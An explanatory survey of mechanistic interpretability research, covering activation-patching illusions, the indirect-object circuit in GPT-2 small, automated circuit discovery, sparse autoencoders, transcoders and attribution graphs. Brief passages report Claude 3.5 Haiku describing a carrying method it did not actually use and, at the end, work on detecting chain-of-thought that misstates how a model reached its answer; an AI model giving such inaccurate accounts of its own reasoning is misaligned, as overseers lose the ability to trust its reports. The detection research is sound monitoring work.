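The MLP column is odd because patching one direction had a large effect, while patching the full activation had a slight opposite effect. Makelov and colleagues explain this with a toy network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Here $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. If the input is 1 and we patch in the activation for an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes 5. The patch works by activating a pathway that the network never uses, even though it appears to have found where the network stores its input.

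An MLP layer has many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. They called the result an "interpretability illusion".

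Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regarded such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also argued that the test was faulty because even $h_3$, the toy network's genuine pathway, would fail it. When they kept only the part of the $h_3$ direction that can affect the output, they calculated an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

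However, that calculation leaves the remaining part shorter than unit length, and Makelov and colleagues define patching with unit vectors. Rescaling the part to unit length brings the output back to 5. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes the test too, because only one direction can affect this network's single output, so the toy network can't show whether the test is sound.

Wu and colleagues have a better argument about GPT-2 itself. The MLP direction changed which name the model chose in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so a component still matters if changing it removes half of the model's preference.

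The two groups mostly agree on where the position information is. Both found it in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching one direction changed the answer in 70 to 75 per cent of cases, and neither thinks the MLP layer normally supplies it. Wu and colleagues also found that no single head in layer 8 was enough to change the answer. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 mattered most, as in the original circuit, but together they changed the answer in less than 20 per cent of cases. The signal seems to be spread over more heads than the table of classes shows.

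### Automated discovery and the choice of ablation

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC starts at the model's output and considers each connection in turn, replacing its signal with the one from a comparison prompt. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the connection.

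Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC against previously published circuits. On a year-completion task, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On indirect-object identification, it beat the two other methods they tried but tended to miss the negative name movers. The results also depended heavily on the choice of comparison prompts and the measure of success.

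That sensitivity affects the reference answers too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. Researchers can ablate whole heads or single connections, replace their values with an average or with the value from another prompt, and do this at every token or only at some. The paper concluded that a faithfulness score partly measures these choices, because the ablation determines the task the circuit has to perform.

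The faithfulness score of the 26-head circuit can depend heavily on how the other heads' outputs are replaced. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues measured 0.956 when they replaced those outputs with averages, and 0.644 when they used values from individual three-name prompts. A circuit's size also depends on the faithfulness threshold. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an automated method needed 1,000 connections to reach 85 per cent faithfulness on this task in a standard model, 4,000 to reach 90 per cent and 16,000 to reach 95 per cent.

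### Does the circuit explain the model's mistakes?

A circuit could match the model's average score by getting the easy prompts right, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether the indirect-object-identification circuit also makes the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. When averages replaced the heads outside the circuit, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. The circuit chose the right name on the rest of the model's errors. Using individual replacement values instead of averages raised agreement on errors to 40.6 per cent but lowered agreement on correct answers to about 91 per cent.

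Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads to restore, and added 63 combinations of head and token position. On new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to 41.3 per cent at most, so the circuit's larger size alone does not explain the improvement.

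The restored heads mostly act through the heads already known. When Zhang and colleagues patched the altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 newly explained errors. Part of the alteration comes from the object in the sentence, since replacing the information about the object with information about a "snack" corrected 107 of the 137. These results largely support the 2022 account of how the name movers choose a name, but the account omits influences assumed irrelevant in the templates.

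In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi report that GPT-2 small gets 79.7 per cent of 300 prompts right, compared with the original 99.3 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable because the scoring differs. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model generate text freely and required its first word to be the right name, while Wang and colleagues compared only the two names. A model that continues with "the" fails the first test, but may still pass the second if it ranks the right name, "Mary", above "John".

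Most of the failures involved one object, "the keys". The model failed on 93.3 per cent of prompts about the keys and 7.5 per cent of the rest, and the rate for keys stayed high in four more samples of prompts. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys", but removing it did not help. The audit counted any word other than the correct name as a failure, so the model did not necessarily choose the wrong person in these cases.

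### Other models, and the circuit as an answer key

It is still uncertain how well the circuit describes models other than GPT-2 small. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that Stanford researchers trained from different random starting points. The smallest set of heads sufficient for the task, at a threshold of 0.9, contained three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. The training recipe shared by those five could explain the difference.

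There is better evidence that the general route is common across models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examines six models, including versions of LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, and extracts a small set of directions at the second mention of the subject and at the last token. Reversing the activity along these directions reversed the answer in every model. Removing the directions at both positions reduced performance to about chance. In GPT-2 small, removing them at the second mention alone was enough, as expected if information about the repeated name passes through that token.

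Because the circuit is well known, it has become a convenient test for AI systems that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on the 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1. For each component of a known circuit, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran patching and attention experiments, and wrote a description. GPT-5 then judged whether the description matched the published one. Across six circuits, two of them for indirect-object identification, the agent did about as well as a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

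Matching the published answer turned out to be poor evidence of good research. Without any experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 listed the circuit's head numbers and their functions from memory, including all the name movers and S-inhibition heads, though it wrongly put two heads in the duplicate-token class. To see how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70 per cent of the results were scrambled, so the results did matter. Below that level it barely changed, which could mean that the systems used memory or that enough of the real pattern remained.

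The reference answers can also be wrong. Researchers had described one head in the indirect-object circuit of another model, Pythia-160M, as a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They exchanged the QK and OV circuits of each pair of heads separately and used the size of the change in output as the distance between the two heads. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means heads in the same group are more interchangeable, Wang and colleagues' classes scored 0.21 and random groupings averaged −0.28. The classes correspond to real similarities between heads, although 0.21 is far from a clean separation.

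## Features, MLP layers and attribution graphs, 2022 to 2026

The indirect-object circuit consists entirely of attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left GPT-2 small's MLP layers unexplained. Elhage and colleagues had called the same omission a major weakness of their 2021 work. MLP layers hold two-thirds of the parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so researchers who ignore the MLP layers cannot fully understand the attention heads either.

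### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition made the neurons hard to interpret. With superposition, a layer with two neurons can store three features. The layer's activations lie in a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but the three features can use directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later layer measures how far the activations point in that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1.

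The arrangement therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and others showed that small trained networks store rarely active features this way. Each neuron then helps represent several unrelated features. In a note added to Elhage and colleagues' article in February 2023, Olah wrote that another group had also found typical language-model neurons to be polysemantic, though some researchers had proposed explanations other than superposition.

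A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to undo superposition. It is trained to reproduce a layer's activations using a much larger set of hidden units, while a penalty keeps nearly all of those units at zero on any one input. Each unit then tends to represent one recurring direction in the activations, which is a candidate feature. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and a separate group led by Cunningham used this method to extract features from small language models. In 2024, Anthropic used it to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

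Finding a circuit requires knowing how features affect one another. An autoencoder describes the activations at only one point, and a typical feature involves many neurons, so it is hard to trace a feature's effect through the next MLP layer. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this with the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active substitute trained to imitate an MLP layer's input-output behaviour. Its features replace the layer's neurons, so researchers can calculate how one feature affects the next.

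### Circuit tracing, step by step

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a complete method on transcoders. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

They first trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

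$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the approximation of the MLP layer's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The largest for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and an error of 11.5 per cent.

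When the transcoder replaced the MLP layers, the resulting model's most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, matching on only half the prompts makes the substitute a poor guide to the original.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore added back the difference between the true MLP outputs and the imitated ones as fixed error terms for each prompt. They also froze the attention patterns and the denominators of the rescaling step at their values for that prompt. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the original's output, so the match is not evidence that both compute it in the same way.

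With those parts frozen, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If the source feature's activation $a_s$ is 2 and the connecting weight $w_{s \to t}$ is 0.3, the source contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the target. If another feature contributes −0.2 and an error term contributes 0.1, the target's total input is 0.5. The target is active if this total exceeds its threshold. The weight covers every direct route between the two features, along the residual stream and through the OV circuits of attention heads. The resulting attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how active features influence one another and the output.

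Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the contributions and scale those arriving at each node to add up to one. If $P$ is the matrix of these shares, $P^2$ gives the influence along two-step paths, $P^3$ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers remove the nodes with little total influence on the output from an attribution graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. They then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles into "supernodes".

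The finished graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the features' activity in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first find the state and then the capital.

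The graph showed two routes from Dallas to "Austin" operating together. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the logit of "Austin". The other was more direct. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals.

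Lindsey and colleagues ran a more convincing test by swapping features between prompts. They traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Swapping in features for a place that was not a US state also worked, but they sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

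These successes are a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then covered only a small part of what the model was doing. Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is also automatic, because the intervention method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues gave the most weight to changes in the model's answer because the method does not guarantee that those will match.

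In broader checks, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the measured effect of ablating the first. They also made the same changes in the corrected substitute model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby steps than for long chains.

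### What the graphs leave out

Error terms affect other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly every node on the scrambled text was an error term, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

The cross-layer design can also misrepresent the model's mechanism. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in layer 1. This made the graph easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model has that loop, the simpler graph shows the wrong mechanism. A February 2026 post on GreaterWrong, *Cross-Layer Transcoders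 are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, makes the stronger claim that training encourages such mismatches.

Each graph also describes only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The apparent "say 'during'" feature is several narrower ones. A researcher can instead study the fixed weights between features, which apply to every prompt, but superposition creates large weights between many unrelated features, and these weights never matter in practice.

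The researchers could read the fixed weights for addition, where they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, some Haiku features respond to the approximate size of the sum, while others respond to a 6 and a 9 in the last digits and promote answers ending in 5. Together they produce 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the answer was 91.

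When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic has since studied what its models can report about their own processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) found that Claude can report on and reason with a small set of its internal representations, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic.

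The work on addition also showed that human labels can be unreliable, which was one of Lin's worries in 2021. Ameisen and colleagues, using only text examples, had mislabelled a "6 plus 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5". They expected worse mistakes in less clear-cut areas, such as the many kinds of refusal feature. They also grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

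### Tracing attention

Freezing attention causes the most serious omission, because the graphs then leave out how the model chooses where to attend, which the induction-head work had explained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows information moving from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not that the model attended to that "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly shows that the answer came from option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

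In principle, the same features can explain attention. A head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is a product of the two residual-stream vectors, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m a_n \,\big(d_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_n\big) + \dots$$

Here $m$ runs over features active at position $i$, $n$ over those at position $j$, and $d$ is the direction that each feature writes to the residual stream. The dots stand for token embeddings, error terms and other contributions. The difficulty is the number of feature pairs, which can be about 55,000 for a single score in a single head if 235 features are active at each position.

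Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and to add these explanations to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of pieces by looking for a few shared directions along which queries and keys align. In large language models, Lee and colleagues found interpretable sets of directions for categories of meaning and for "binding", which links items that belong together.

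These methods are not yet standard. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduced an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. The library still freezes attention, and the paper lists changing this as future work. The paper also reports the computing resources needed to train a transcoder outside a large company. Training one for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 17 hours on eight H100 processors, and the stored activations took up about 4 terabytes after compression.

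### Planning in open models

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" presented evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The next line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time, and Haiku worded the rest of the line to fit. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

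Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used it to look for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word caused the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

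Their simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. In a similar task, smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog" even though they could work out that one dog was left.

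The graphs contained features for "accountant" before the model had chosen the article. Setting such features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five greatly improved results on the prompts that models had got wrong. Boosting random features did not help. Neither change had much effect on prompts that required "a", presumably because "a" is the default. The boost also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests they have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

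Hanna and Ameisen got a different result with rhyming couplets. They collected 985 opening lines, and the largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of its second lines. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and boosted those for another. The largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so these features influence a word several tokens later. But the words before the rhyme did not suit the new ending any better than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models planned forward but showed little sign of working backward from the planned ending.

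Hanna and Ameisen changed features for sounds, which leave many possible final words, whereas Lindsey and colleagues activated features for particular words. Hanna and Ameisen's result is therefore not a straightforward failure to replicate the Haiku result. When they instead boosted features for particular words in short stories, larger models more often wrote a suitable phrase around the word, such as "in the night". They found features for particular words in only a small minority of the couplets.

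### Back to images

Researchers have also applied the method to images, where circuits research began. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B, which turns a picture into 256 image tokens and processes them together with text. They trained a transcoder for each of the 34 MLP layers in its language model. Text examples cannot show what a feature on an image token means, so the researchers also mapped which regions of the picture the image encoder had attended to.

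Yang and colleagues report that features combining visual and verbal meaning appear only in the later layers, and that features for similar-looking things cluster together. However, they ran all their interventions on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. The results show that the circuits control this modified model, which is weaker evidence about Gemma itself than the Sacramento swap gives about Haiku.

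In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested their graphs more strictly on FLUX.1, which generates images from text by removing noise in steps. Each graph explains one feature at one step and takes about 40 minutes to compute on an H100. When they altered features, they used a transcoder to replace only the MLP layers containing those features. In ten experiments, annotators compared images without knowing which intervention had produced them. The model tends to give an object its usual colour. Altering features chosen from a graph corrected this more often than altering the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than altering features chosen because they were active at the same time.

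### Simpler models and practical usefulness

Researchers use transcoders to interpret a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI instead trained small transformers to be easier to interpret from the start, by keeping nearly all the weights at zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and a researcher can read the circuit from the model's own weights rather than from a substitute such as a transcoder. On simple tasks with Python code, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar loss. However, for a model of a given size, sparser weights make predictions worse, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

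In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for starting from a concrete safety problem, using the simplest method that works, and judging progress by measurable results rather than by how much of a network people can reverse-engineer. Earlier that year, the team found that simple linear classifiers trained on a model's activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers that used sparse-autoencoder features.

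Researchers have begun to test attribution graphs in this way. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, used them to detect when a model's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached its answer. Full graphs for long reasoning take too much compute, so they traced only a few informative tokens in each sentence. Their detector outperformed the alternatives they tested on four datasets. But it uses a second neural network to compress each graph into a list of numbers, so it can work without anyone understanding the circuits.
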